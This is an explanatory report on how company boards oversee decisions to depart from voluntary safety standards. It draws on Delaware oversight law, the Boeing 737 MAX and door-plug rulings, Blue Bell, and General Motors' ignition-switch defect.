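# Board Oversight of Decisions to Depart from Voluntary Safety Standards in High-Hazard Companies

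## What counts as departing from a voluntary safety standard, and who decides?

A voluntary safety standard is a written safety requirement that no law obliges a company to meet. It may come from a standards body, an industry group or the company itself. Companies whose products or plants can kill many people work under many such standards. Public authorities and accident investigators also give them advice that they may lawfully decline. A departure is a decision not to follow such a standard or such advice. Many departures are sensible, but a few have preceded disasters. The company behind the Titan submersible, which imploded in 2023 with five people aboard, had declined to have an outside body certify the vessel.

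Such companies are usually called "high-hazard". The OECD's *Corporate Governance for Process Safety* (2012), a guide for the heads of chemical and oil companies, also applies to any other organisation whose processes or substances could seriously endanger many people or the environment, on or off its site. Makers of aircraft, cars and submersibles are high-hazard in a looser sense, since their design decisions can kill people far away.

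### Four kinds of rule

Law is the simplest kind of standard because a company cannot lawfully decline to follow it. For example, the European Union has required new car models since 2024, and every new vehicle since July 2026, to carry a system that tracks the driver's gaze and warns of distraction. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, notes this requirement in a report on two car crashes.

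Standards bodies write voluntary standards. The Penn Program on Regulation (2022) lists the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the National Fire Protection Association among these bodies. ISO describes its own standards as voluntary and gives national law precedence over them. Few American regulations require a company to have a formal system for managing its safety risks, but ISO and other bodies publish standards for such systems, which companies may choose to adopt. ISO points out that compliance with a voluntary standard becomes compulsory when a government copies the standard into a regulation or refers to it there. The same standard can therefore be optional in one country and binding in another.

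A regulatory recommendation is advice from a public authority or accident investigator. In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) made two such recommendations to Ford after fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, the company's hands-free driving system. It asked Ford to make the car's driver monitoring add up short glances away from the road and distinguish a driver watching the road from one watching a phone held in front of the windscreen. It also asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on during BlueCruise driving and to curb speeding. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* gives the full wording. Ford promised to take the recommendations "under serious consideration", according to Fortune's *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren't actually safer* (2026). Ford is not required to do more, because enforcement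 power lies with another agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), as ArcaMax reported. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, also cannot enforce its recommendations, and it tells recipients that they are not mandatory.

Finally, a company may publish its own safety policy. Examples include AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and the safeguards it then applies. The company writes and interprets the policy, and can change it without outside approval.

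More than one kind of rule can apply to a single component, such as a car's driver monitoring. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates cars for safety, gives its top ratings only to cars that warn the driver after three seconds of looking away, or after short glances away that total ten seconds within half a minute. The Fords in the two crashes allowed five seconds and did not add up short glances. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, had published test protocols in March 2024, but the United States had no federal performance standard for driver monitoring. The NTSB had asked SAE International, an engineers' standards body, to help NHTSA write one, never received an answer, and closed the request as unacceptable in 2026. A gap between a product and a standard becomes a departure when somebody at the company knows of the standard and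 decides not to close the gap. This evidence doesn't establish that Ford made such a decision, because the cars were 2022 models and the NTSB compared them with a Euro NCAP protocol from October 2025.

### Four forms of departure

Suppose an industry standard calls for a refinery to test each pressure-relief valve every twelve months, and the refinery's managers find this inconvenient. They have four ways to avoid testing that often.

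Companies can refuse the standard and test on whatever schedule they prefer. They may give reasons or simply not respond, which has the same practical effect but doesn't require anyone at the company to sign a reason. After a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the NTSB asked six carmakers in 2017 to find a better way to tell whether a driver was paying attention than sensing a hand on the steering wheel. It later repeated the request, and it rates five of the responses acceptable and one unacceptable. In October 2021 its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Tesla that the company had not answered the four-year-old recommendations, according to the Associated Press' *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (2021). IndustryWeek's *US Officials Slam Tesla Over Inaction on Safety Upgrades* reported that the other five had replied and described what they were doing.

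It is hard to say how often recipients refuse. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* lists 67 recommendations closed as acceptable in 2025 and 9 closed as unacceptable, but those figures include government agencies and unions as well as companies, and most recommendations stay open for several years before the NTSB closes them.

The refinery's managers can also adopt the standard and grant a waiver, a recorded permission not to meet it in a specific case. For example, they might let one valve run for fourteen months between tests because testing it would mean shutting down half the plant. The twelve-month rule still applies to every other valve, and the waiver is on file with the valve number, a date and a signature.

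A company can also read a rule narrowly. It might take "each valve" to mean each valve in service, which leaves out the ones on a standby unit. Even concrete rules allow this. *Safety regulation*, a study by Hale, Borys and Adams of how companies handle safety rules, gives the example of an instruction that all personnel on a construction site must wear approved hard hats. Someone still has to decide who approves the hats, whether a visitor counts as personnel and whether the site includes the office. A rule that states only a goal, such as making a workplace safe "so far as is reasonably practicable", leaves far more room for interpretation, because the company must decide what the words mean before it can decide how to comply.

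Last, they can rewrite the rule if it is their own or if they have copied the industry's text into a company manual. For example, changing a twelve-month limit for valves to twenty-four months can make every valve in the refinery compliant again the same day.

Narrow reading and rewriting are much harder for a board to see than refusal or waiver. When a company turns down an investigator's recommendation, the investigator usually has a letter saying so, or notices that none came, and may publish a rating. A waiver is by definition on record. A narrow reading may leave no trace, because the engineer who decided what "each valve" means probably thought of it as ordinary work, and the monthly figures show full compliance. Rewriting leaves a document, but compliance reports compare practice with the version now in force, so a director would have to compare the old text with the new one and ask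 why the number changed. The OECD suggests that leaders ask themselves, among other questions, whether their audits test that procedures really control the risk, "rather than compliance only". The refinery would pass an audit of compliance alone under either method.

Both methods can still be legitimate. Every rule needs interpretation, and a company that never revised its standards would soon be following outdated ones.

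### From the engineer to the directors

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors. The directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, and they approve strategy and the largest spending. Most directors of a large listed company have no other role in it, and they meet only several times a year. Between meetings, management (the chief executive and the executives below) runs the company. The board oversees management by questioning it, approving some decisions and occasionally overruling one. Under the OECD guidance, leaders may delegate safety tasks to competent people but remain responsible and accountable. However, the guidance counts both directors and chief executives as "senior leaders", so it does not settle which of them should make a given decision.

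Many boards of high-hazard companies hand the detailed work to a safety committee, a small group of directors who oversee the safety of products or operations. Boeing (2019) announced the chairman of its new Aerospace Safety Committee six months after the second fatal crash of a 737 MAX. Under Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2025), the committee has at least three members, all independent directors. They review the company's safety management system, look twice a year at how it handles concerns submitted through an internal "Speak Up" portal, and examine its responses to accident investigators' findings. They can hire outside experts at the company's expense. They report to the full board, and on most matters they can only review and recommend.

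The charter has no clause on waivers or departures from standards. If Boeing declined an NTSB recommendation, the decision would fall within the committee's review of responses to investigations. Directors could also learn of a rewritten policy, because briefings must contain enough for them to understand management's judgment in "developing new safety policies and procedures". A single waiver, or a narrow reading of a design rule, would probably reach them only if the chief engineer or chief aerospace safety officer considered it a significant safety issue.

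Information reaches the committee through a reporting line, the chain of people who pass facts and decisions between safety staff, executives and the board. An engineer typically reports to a team manager, who reports to a head of engineering or of a plant, who reports to the chief executive. Safety specialists may have their own chain. Some companies also let certain officers bypass the chief executive. At Boeing, the chief engineer, the chief aerospace safety officer and several other officers can speak to the committee directly in closed session.

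Whom safety staff report to affects what the board hears. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, says BP's safety experts had little power before the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico because they answered to commercial managers who tended to put production first. In the passage quoted in Understanding Society's *Safety culture or safety behavior?* (2018), he adds that BP afterwards reversed the arrangement and that the board now hears its safety staff clearly.

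Companies differ, but they usually handle a departure roughly as follows. When a new standard or recommendation is issued, or an existing one affects a project, engineers compare it with what the company already does. If they find a gap, someone responsible for a budget or deadline, often the project manager, proposes leaving it open. Safety staff estimate the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the chosen safeguards in place, and someone else estimates what compliance would cost. A plant manager or senior engineer decides small cases, and a vice president or the chief executive decides larger ones. The board safety committee may then be asked to approve the departure, see it mentioned in a briefing, or not be told about it. At every step, someone judges whether the matter is important enough to pass upward, and that person is often the one who wants the departure.

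### The dispute over permitting departures

*Working to rule, or working safely?* contrasts two views of rules among workplace safety researchers, which bear on whether companies should have this freedom at all. In the first, rules are fixed limits, and a breach is misbehaviour that managers should suppress. In the second, rules are guidance, and much of an expert's skill lies in adapting them to the case at hand.

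Most of the material for the second picture comes from Hale and colleagues. They argue that very few rules have no exceptions, and that the more exactly a rule prescribes an action, the more situations it fails to fit, including some where following it is dangerous. Companies tend to know more than regulators about new technology in their industry, and regulators often respond more slowly, so detailed rules can hold an industry to outdated methods. Agencies with overlapping territory issue conflicting rules. Firms that merely follow other people's instructions also stop studying their own risks. This evidence comes largely from binding regulation, and some of it consists of companies' complaints. Hale and colleagues extend the analysis to some voluntary rules, but note that companies can opt out of those. That option answers much of the criticism, because a standard that fits nine plants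 out of ten is tolerable if the tenth can decline it, while a law with the same wording might not be.

Hopkins argues in a 2010 paper (abstract in Future Media Training's *Professor Andrew Hopkins' Working Papers*) that people who must make the final decision need rules to follow, because an instruction to manage risk gives them very little guidance. He extends this argument to investment and design decisions, though he grants that it is more controversial there. His examples include the 2005 accidents at BP's Texas City refinery and at the Buncefield fuel depot in England.

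The two BlueCruise crashes killed three people, all of them outside the Fords, while each Ford driver had minor injuries (NTSB, 2026). Ford was far from solely to blame. In the Philadelphia crash, which killed two of the three, the NTSB put the driver's alcohol impairment and distraction first and listed Ford's loose control of speed as a contributing factor. But the people who died had no say in how long the car would let its driver look away. Industrial plants also expose their neighbours to risk. An explosion at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse in 2001 killed 31 people, injured more than 2,500 and seriously damaged about 10,000 homes. Whatever the cause in a given case, a company that skips a safeguard keeps the money it saves, while people outside the company may bear much of the added risk.

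Hale and colleagues would leave companies to work out their own safe behaviour only if the people doing it have the time, motivation, competence and authority. A company may well have the competence to judge that a standard does not fit its new design, but its motivation is more doubtful when it keeps the savings and the danger falls on people outside it. That is the best reason for having someone other than the managers who propose them decide on some departures.

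A board cannot decide every departure from a voluntary standard. A large company may have hundreds open at once, most directors lack the engineering knowledge to judge a valve, and a board that approved every waiver would be doing management's job and would find it awkward to criticise the results. The board might decide departures that could kill many people outside the company, that no one could reverse once the product was in use, or that go against the advice of the company's own safety staff. It might also decide whether to rewrite a standard, because a rewrite settles every later case at once. For the rest, it may be enough to inform the directors, provided that they see the departures together, because a manager who signed only one or two waivers for late valve tests would not notice that forty of them, each with a reasonable excuse, mean the refinery has stopped testing its valves.

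## What does the law require directors to know about safety?

Most of the largest American companies, including Boeing, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's judges largely decide what American directors owe their companies. The judges have developed a duty of oversight, called the Caremark duty after the 1996 case that began it. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports the company's central legal and safety risks to the board, and they must attend to the reports. No Delaware statute lists the safety facts that a board must know.

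Directors owe this duty to the company. The passengers or neighbours whom its products might kill have separate claims. When shareholders sued over the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, they sought to recover some of the billions of dollars the crashes had cost Boeing. The judge acknowledged that this might seem callous (Zurn, 2021, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*).

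### How an oversight claim works

Employees of Caremark International, a health-care company, had allegedly broken the laws governing health-care providers. The government investigated for four years, shareholders sued the directors, and the two sides settled. Allen (1996) only had to decide whether the settlement was fair, but his opinion, *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, also explained when directors might be liable for wrongdoing they had not known about. He thought such a claim was possibly the hardest in corporation law to win.

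The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. AmSouth, a bank, had paid about $50 million in fines and penalties over alleged violations of anti-money-laundering laws, as Richards, Layton & Finger's *The AmSouth Litigation* (2006) recounts. Shareholders sued fifteen current and former directors. They conceded that the directors had seen no warnings but argued that the board had no system that could have produced any. The court upheld the dismissal.

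Since then shareholders have been able to make two kinds of claim. In a no-system claim, they allege that the directors never tried to set up a way for the board to hear about a central risk. In a red-flag claim, they allege that the board received a warning, through such a system or some other way, and consciously ignored it. A red flag is a warning that reaches directors and signals illegality or serious harm to the company clearly enough that they must act.

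Both claims require bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were failing in their duty. Even gross negligence isn't enough. A board may have breached its duty if it knew it had no way of hearing about safety and left things that way, but not if it set up a weak reporting system because it misjudged the danger.

Shareholders also face a procedural obstacle. The claim belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whom the company sues. To sue on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, shareholders must either ask the board to bring the case or persuade a judge that asking would be pointless. They usually try to persuade the judge, which requires showing that a majority of the directors could not consider the request impartially, typically because those directors face a substantial likelihood of liability.

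Shareholders must support their claim with specific facts about what the directors knew and did, before they can question anyone under oath. Most of those facts come from minutes and other records that Delaware law lets shareholders inspect. Boeing handed over more than 630,000 pages in the crash case, according to the law firm Weil Gotshal. If the judge lets the case proceed, the shareholders can obtain more evidence and are in a strong position to settle. But the judge reads the complaint in their favour at this stage, so nothing has yet been proved against the directors.

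### Blue Bell and the first Boeing ruling

For two decades these suits nearly always failed. A case about Blue Bell, a company that made only ice cream, improved their odds. In early 2015, listeria bacteria in its products killed three people. According to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, Blue Bell recalled all its products, closed all its plants and laid off more than a third of its staff.

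In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court reasoned that a court may infer bad faith if a board makes no effort to stay informed about a compliance issue "intrinsically critical" to the business. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the passage. The ruling revived a suit against directors that a lower court had dismissed. According to VanHofwegen's case summary, managers received ten reports of listeria in the year before an outbreak, and the board's minutes for that year mention none of them. The directors heard some favourable news about food safety but did not get important reports that were much worse. The board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it, and no procedure requiring managers to report on it. Nominal compliance with food regulations did not protect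 the directors, because routine compliance work seldom reaches a board.

Boeing's board was much the same before the crashes. None of its five standing committees was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk, but in practice mainly financial risk. It never discussed the 737 MAX's safety while Boeing developed and sold the aircraft, up to its grounding in 2019. Employees could take concerns to an internal safety review board, but it had no link to the directors. John Briggs, a former director, said the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

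The directors approved the MAX in August 2011. Three people who were present recalled that no director asked whether putting larger engines on an old design would affect safety. The engines tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added software, known as MCAS, to push it down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, against the engineering principle that one failed part should not make a whole system fail. In 2013 engineers proposed adding a feature from another Boeing model to detect false readings. Managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. Zurn does not mention the directors ever hearing of the proposal.

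The first 737 MAX crash, off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killed 189 people. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to the board about it a week later and said the fleet was safe. The directors' first call about the crash, on 23 November, was optional. At their December meeting, they had five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash and other matters. In February 2019 they decided to delay any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished. Two weeks after that decision, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people on board. Boeing's heads of engineering and safety for commercial aircraft first briefed the board in April.

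Zurn let both kinds of claim proceed. The board had no committee for aircraft safety and received safety news only when management chose to send it, which supported the no-system claim. The Indonesian crash was itself a red flag, and press reports had linked it to MCAS. Shareholders often struggle to show bad faith, but here some of the evidence came from the directors. After the second crash, one of them, Arthur Collins, proposed that the board devote a whole meeting to quality. He recalled that every board meeting began with product safety at another company where he and Boeing's lead director, David Calhoun, had both been directors. Calhoun told newspapers that Boeing's board had met very quickly after the first crash and considered grounding the fleet. Zurn accepted the shareholders' allegation that these statements were false, and inferred that Calhoun knew what the board should have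 been doing.

The two sides agreed to settle in November 2021, so no court tested the allegations at trial. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, the largest settlement in Delaware for a failure of board oversight, according to Exame's *O caso Boeing 737 MAX levou conselheiros aos tribunais* (2026). The terms required regular reports to the board's Aerospace Safety Committee and at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. Boeing also agreed to split the roles of chief executive and chair and to appoint a safety ombudsman for five years.

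### The door-plug ruling

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that covers an unused doorway, blew off a 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. Boeing workers repairing defective rivets had removed four bolts and never put them back. They made no record of the removal, and nobody inspected the work. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) auditors later alleged 97 failures to comply with the agency's rules at Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems. Three public pension funds sued Boeing's directors and officers.

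The same judge, Zurn (2026), dismissed the case in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* on 13 August 2026. The funds could hardly claim that Boeing had no reporting system, because the board had met at least every two months and discussed aircraft safety every time. The Aerospace Safety Committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. It met within a day of the accident and twice more in the following week.

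The directors had also received many reports. Every board meeting included an update on safety and quality risks in the commercial aircraft business, and the chief aerospace safety officer reported twice a year. The safety committee saw a register of risks, accounts of recent incidents, figures on repairs to defective work, and reports of employees' concerns. The audit committee received a yearly report on compliance risks.

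So the funds brought a red-flag claim. They filled 95 pages with warnings from these reports and argued that the directors had ignored dozens of red flags. Zurn objected that this would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. She did not number her requirements for a red flag, but lawyers have since sorted them into four. In the version in Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a warning counts only if:

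- it actually reaches the directors
- it signals illegality or impending serious harm to the company so clearly that the need to act is evident
- the directors consciously ignore it
- it is closely connected to the harm that follows.

Most of the funds' examples failed at least one of these requirements. The reports described an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic, which Zurn regarded as an ordinary business risk. They also recorded too much debris left inside new aircraft, but the debris was unrelated to the missing bolts. Some employees had wrongly certified manufacturing steps as complete. Directors received a 2023 compliance report stating that this problem had held steady since 2021 and that the remedies had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn thought management was working on the problem and saw no need for the board to intervene.

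One example was more closely related to the accident. FAA rules require a record whenever someone removes a part, and the yearly compliance reports mentioned formal FAA actions against Boeing. The funds said some of these actions concerned removal records. But the reports did not state what the actions were about, and the funds could not show that the directors knew.

The funds also argued that the board had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or legally. They compared Boeing with Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive had allegedly flouted mine-safety law to save money. Zurn found the comparison weak because the targets themselves broke no law and the funds' own complaint showed management postponing them when problems arose. In April 2022, management expected to build 38 MAX aircraft a month by the end of that year, but by December it had moved the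 date to mid-2023. Zurn treated the choice of a monthly target as a business decision, which courts presume directors make in good faith.

*Pension Funds Appeal Boeing Safety Suit To Del. High Court* (Corso, 2026) reported in November that the pension funds have asked the Delaware Supreme Court to revive the suit, so the ruling may not stand.

### When the departure breaks no law

The distinction between legal and business risk matters for departures from voluntary standards because they usually break no law. Zurn quoted an earlier ruling about Goldman Sachs that "legal, if risky, actions" within management's discretion are not red flags. On that view, directors might read a list of fifty declined recommendations and find no red flags.

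A 2025 case about Regions Bank shows how much directors' liability depends on whether the company broke the law. The directors took about a year and a half to end a practice that they had learned was illegal, allegedly because they wanted time to replace the revenue. The court let the suit proceed, according to Yim, Cohen and colleagues in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*. If the directors had instead delayed adopting a voluntary standard for as long and for the same reason, that would probably have been an ordinary business decision.

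A lawful departure from a voluntary standard might still raise a red flag, though. Delaware judges describe a red flag as a sign that the company is breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", and a company can be headed for a trauma while obeying every rule. Zurn also cited a 2022 ruling in which the judge noted that no Delaware court had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk, but said he could imagine an extreme case. The law firms' summaries differ on this point. Debevoise's four requirements leave room for a claim over a lawful departure that clearly threatens disaster. Yim and colleagues separately require that the warning not concern routine business risk, which would make such a claim harder. The Indonesian crash doesn't settle the question, because press reports afterward alleged that Boeing had withheld information from regulators, which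 would have been unlawful.

A departure can also become unlawful because of something else the company has done. Boeing promised the Department of Justice in 2021 that it would improve its compliance controls, and breaking such a promise has legal consequences even if no statute required the controls. American workplace-safety law requires employers to protect workers from recognised hazards, and inspectors can use an industry standard as evidence that a hazard was well known. A company that tells investors it follows a standard, then stops without telling them, may have misled them. A federal court has allowed investors' claims over Boeing's statements about its safety to proceed, although an appeals court ruled in August 2026 that the investors could not yet sue as a class. A company that publishes its own safety policy may face more legal risk from having published it than from departing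 from it.

Suppose that managers at the refinery with the twelve-month standard for valve tests ask the board to let them test every twenty-four months. They tell the board in writing that the change would save $6 million a year and that no law sets an interval. The head of process safety objects in writing. The directors question both sides for an hour, ask an outside engineer for an opinion, and approve the change. Nineteen months after its last test, a valve sticks and causes an explosion that kills eleven people.

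A derivative suit against these directors would probably fail before they had to testify. Under the business judgement rule, Delaware courts presume that directors acted loyally, in good faith and with adequate information, and do not review whether the decision was correct. Shareholders might argue that the directors were careless, but the charters of most large Delaware companies spare directors from paying damages for carelessness.

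The case would be harder if the safety head had told the directors in the paper that three valves had already failed at fourteen months and that another failure would probably kill people, and they had approved the change in two minutes without asking a question. They would then have been warned of the very harm that followed. Shareholders could argue that no director acting in good faith would have ignored that warning. The directors would reply that they weighed a lawful risk and got it wrong. Neither Boeing ruling settles this, though Japanese shareholders raised a related question in their case against the former leaders of TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant.

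If the plant manager lengthens the interval himself and the board never hears of it, the directors are in little legal danger as long as the company has a working safety committee that receives regular reports. They tried to stay informed, and they cannot have consciously ignored something they did not know about. In the door-plug case, Zurn set aside several accounts of retaliation against whistleblowers because the funds did not allege that the board had known of them.

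If the refinery's board had no safety committee and no regular safety reports, the shareholders could bring a claim like the one against Blue Bell, and it might well survive. But if they won, it would be because the board had no system for overseeing safety, and the longer test interval would only be context. Even this claim may depend on regulation. Blue Bell and Boeing were both closely regulated, and Zurn mentioned this when explaining why aircraft safety demanded rigorous oversight. Shareholders would be making a newer argument if no regulator covered their company's dangerous product.

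The duty thus gives directors a strong reason to set up a reporting system, but a much weaker reason to require that it cover lawful departures from voluntary standards. A board that wants to be told about those departures will generally have to require it in its own rules.

### Officers and the company's records

Until 2023 it was unclear whether officers, the senior executives who decide the larger departures, owed a duty of oversight. Boeing's lawyers argued in 2021 that they did not, and Zurn left the question open. In January 2023, in a case about McDonald's former head of human resources, who had allegedly ignored signs of sexual harassment, another Delaware judge ruled that officers do owe the duty. It applies mainly within their own areas of responsibility and includes reporting red flags upward. A chief engineer who learned of a serious illegality and deliberately kept it from the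 board could therefore breach the duty.

A company's charter can protect directors, but not officers, from damages for carelessness in a derivative suit. In practice, officers' added exposure is limited, because the claim against an officer also belongs to the company. Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers in both cases because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to decide whether to sue them. Enforcement therefore falls largely to the directors, who are unlikely to sue an officer over a departure they approved.

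Shareholders also have less access to evidence since March 2025, when Delaware's legislature narrowed the records they can inspect before suing. They can generally obtain minutes, formal board papers and similar documents, but must meet a much harder test to obtain emails. The shareholders in the first Boeing case relied on emails between directors, including the one in which Collins proposed a meeting on quality. A shareholder today might never see such a message. Formal board papers also would not normally include a waiver that a plant manager signed and kept in the plant's files.

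### Did Boeing's directors win on oversight or on paperwork?

Many corporate lawyers read the 2026 ruling as a reward for conscientious boards. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a firm that advises large companies, called a good-faith and properly documented effort at oversight "a bulwark" against liability. Nelles, Traps and colleagues draw a similar lesson in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, though their firm represents Boeing in the case. The evidence for this reading goes beyond the number of meetings. Boeing's directors authorised a $100 million investment in Spirit three months before the blowout, partly to meet its operational needs, and management delayed production increases when defects appeared.

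A less flattering reading is that directors can now protect themselves by keeping good files. Yim and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, but they think Zurn took a narrower view of red flags than other recent judges, and they note that some of the violations in the reports had persisted for years. The removal records are the most troubling example, because a compliance report that mentioned FAA actions without giving their subject helped the directors, while a more informative one might have given the pension funds the red flag they needed. A company's lawyers could conclude that board reports should be regular but not too specific.

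Both readings fit part of the case. The handling of the production targets looks like real oversight, since somebody changed the plan in response to the reports. The handling of the false certifications looks more like paperwork, because the directors received updates for two years on a problem that did not improve, and the judge did not require them to act. A judge at this stage sees mainly documents and must presume good faith, so she can tell more easily whether a board received reports than whether it used them. After the 2021 ruling, Weil Gotshal warned directors that shareholders would treat anything missing from the records as if it had never happened. The 2025 limits on emails make the formal record even more important.

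A board that lawfully departs from a voluntary safety standard therefore has good reason to record what it decided and why. The minutes would probably defeat a derivative suit. An accident investigator could also use them to identify which directors had accepted the risk.

### The British approach

British law sets a stricter standard for the decision itself. Under the Companies Act 2006, directors must use reasonable care, skill and diligence, so they can breach their duty through carelessness even when they act in good faith. However, shareholders need a court's permission to sue on the company's behalf, and such suits are rare.

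The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", even where no specific rule covers the danger. The safety regulator also approves codes of practice. Departing from an approved code is not in itself an offence, but if prosecutors show that a company did not follow the relevant part, the company must prove that it met the law some other way. Most private industry standards do not have this status, though inspectors use them as evidence of good practice.

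If the refinery were in Britain and the twelve-month interval came from an approved code, its directors would need to know whether testing every twenty-four months, combined with any other safeguards at the plant, still met the Act, not just whether the code was compulsory. Directors can also be prosecuted personally if the company's offence results from their neglect. English judges have accepted that neglect can include a director's failure to ask about a danger when the circumstances should have prompted a question.

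## Why do boards often not hear of a departure?

Directors can ask about a danger only if something prompts them to, and very little did at General Motors (GM) and BP. Staff at each company departed from one of their company's own standards. GM's directors learned of the departure twelve years later, after dozens of people had died. BP's directors received safety reports every year but learned little from them about how dangerous the company's Texas City refinery had become before it exploded in 2005.

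### The General Motors ignition switch

In 2002 Raymond DeGiorgio, a GM engineer, approved an ignition switch for a new family of small cars. GM's specification required at least 15 newton-centimetres of turning force to move the key out of "run", so that a light knock would not turn off the engine. That February an engineer at Delphi, the supplier, had reported a force as low as 9.5, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. The engineer also warned that a stiffer switch might crack, wear out early or develop electrical faults. DeGiorgio replied that if the change would destroy the switch, Delphi should do nothing. This may have been a defensible compromise, but nobody recorded it as a departure from the specification.

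Most of the public evidence about the next twelve years comes from Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired in 2014 to find out why it had taken so long to recall the cars. His firm interviewed more than 230 witnesses. In his Senate testimony, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014), Valukas said that the engineers investigating the Chevrolet Cobalt, one of the cars with the switch, did not learn until 2013 that the switch fell short of the specification.

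As early as 2004, some GM engineers found that a driver who grazed the key could turn off a moving Cobalt's engine. One of them forwarded a complaint about this to DeGiorgio and asked whether the ignition switch had a torque specification and met it. Fortune (2014) reported that he never answered.

GM's engineers classified the stalling as a customer satisfaction problem. They believed drivers could still steer a stalled car without power steering, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). They did not know that turning the key to "accessory" also disabled the airbags, so a knock that turned the key could both cause a crash and leave the driver without airbags. Because they saw no safety defect, they debated in one committee after another whether any repair was worth its cost.

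At the end of February 2005, GM warned its dealers, but not the public, that the engine could stall and that customers should take unnecessary items off their key chains. Valukas' *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) recounts that a presentation to a committee the next day offered two "Best Solutions", neither of which changed the ignition switch. Product safety staff tried to reproduce the complaints by driving around a company car park, and in June they found little reason for concern, Insurance Journal (2014) reported. Valukas later found that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees", but he could not work out who had made the decisions (quoted in Atlanta Black Star, *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*).

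In 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch but left the part number unchanged. Investigators who later compared crashes could not understand why airbags failed in the older Cobalts and worked in the newer ones, since according to the records they all had the same switch. When they asked DeGiorgio, he said he had never changed the switch.

People outside GM had linked the airbag failures to the ignition switch by 2007. Inside the company, the lawyers came closest to making that link. In 2010 King & Spalding, an outside law firm, warned GM's legal department that an airbag failure in one lawsuit might lead to punitive damages. It gave a similar warning in 2011, and in 2012 a second firm linked the failures to the switch. In April 2013 an expert working for the family of a driver who had died compared two switches and found that GM had altered the part. King & Spalding then advised GM that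 a jury would almost certainly find the original switch unreasonably dangerous.

GM settled that case for $5 million. Michael Millikin, the general counsel, had to approve any settlement above that amount, so this one did not go to him. Two committees of lawyers handled smaller sums. One met weekly and could approve up to $1.5 million, and the other met monthly. Millikin testified that he first heard of the defect in February 2014. *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation* (Glasscock, 2015), the ruling on a shareholders' suit, gives these limits and does not suggest that the lawyers chose the figure to keep the case from him. The rule was enough to do that, because whether he heard about a settlement depended on its size.

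GM began the recall on 7 February 2014 and extended it twice by the end of March. It eventually covered about 2.6 million cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. Glasscock's figure of 13 million includes other ignition-switch recalls that year. At least 13 people were known to have died when Valukas reported. The Los Angeles Times' *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million* (2015) reported that the company's compensation fund later considered 4,343 claims and accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

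No law had set the torque figure, so DeGiorgio's approval in 2002 broke only GM's own rule. But American carmakers must notify the regulator within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect, and GM paid a $35 million penalty for failing to do so. Calling the stalling a customer satisfaction issue lowered its priority. It also meant that, while the label lasted, GM's staff had no reason to think the five days had begun.

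### What GM's directors received instead

Valukas found that nobody told General Motors' board about the defective ignition switch before February 2014. No board committee was responsible for all vehicle safety, and the board's reporting system did not require engineers or lawyers to tell directors about serious defects. The directors rarely discussed individual recalls.

GM's directors did receive customers' complaint letters, satisfaction surveys, the warranty cost per vehicle and information about other carmakers' recalls. A committee reviewed the company's top 25 risks, one of which was "quality". In March 2012 that committee's papers listed incidents in which customers died or were hurt as events that would trigger the risk. The entry for action required of management or the board was "none". By then GM's lawyers had received two warnings about punitive damages.

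The shareholders argued that the directors had failed in their duty of oversight. Glasscock dismissed the suit in June 2015. In his view, the shareholders had shown that GM should have had a better reporting system, but not that it had none, and they had identified no red flag that the directors ignored. He accepted that the directors might have been negligent, but the claim required more than negligence. The Delaware Supreme Court heard the appeal in February 2016 and affirmed his decision the next day, in *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation* (2016). Both rulings came before the Blue Bell and Boeing cases, and a judge today might be less willing to dismiss a suit against the directors of a carmaker whose board had no committee for vehicle safety.

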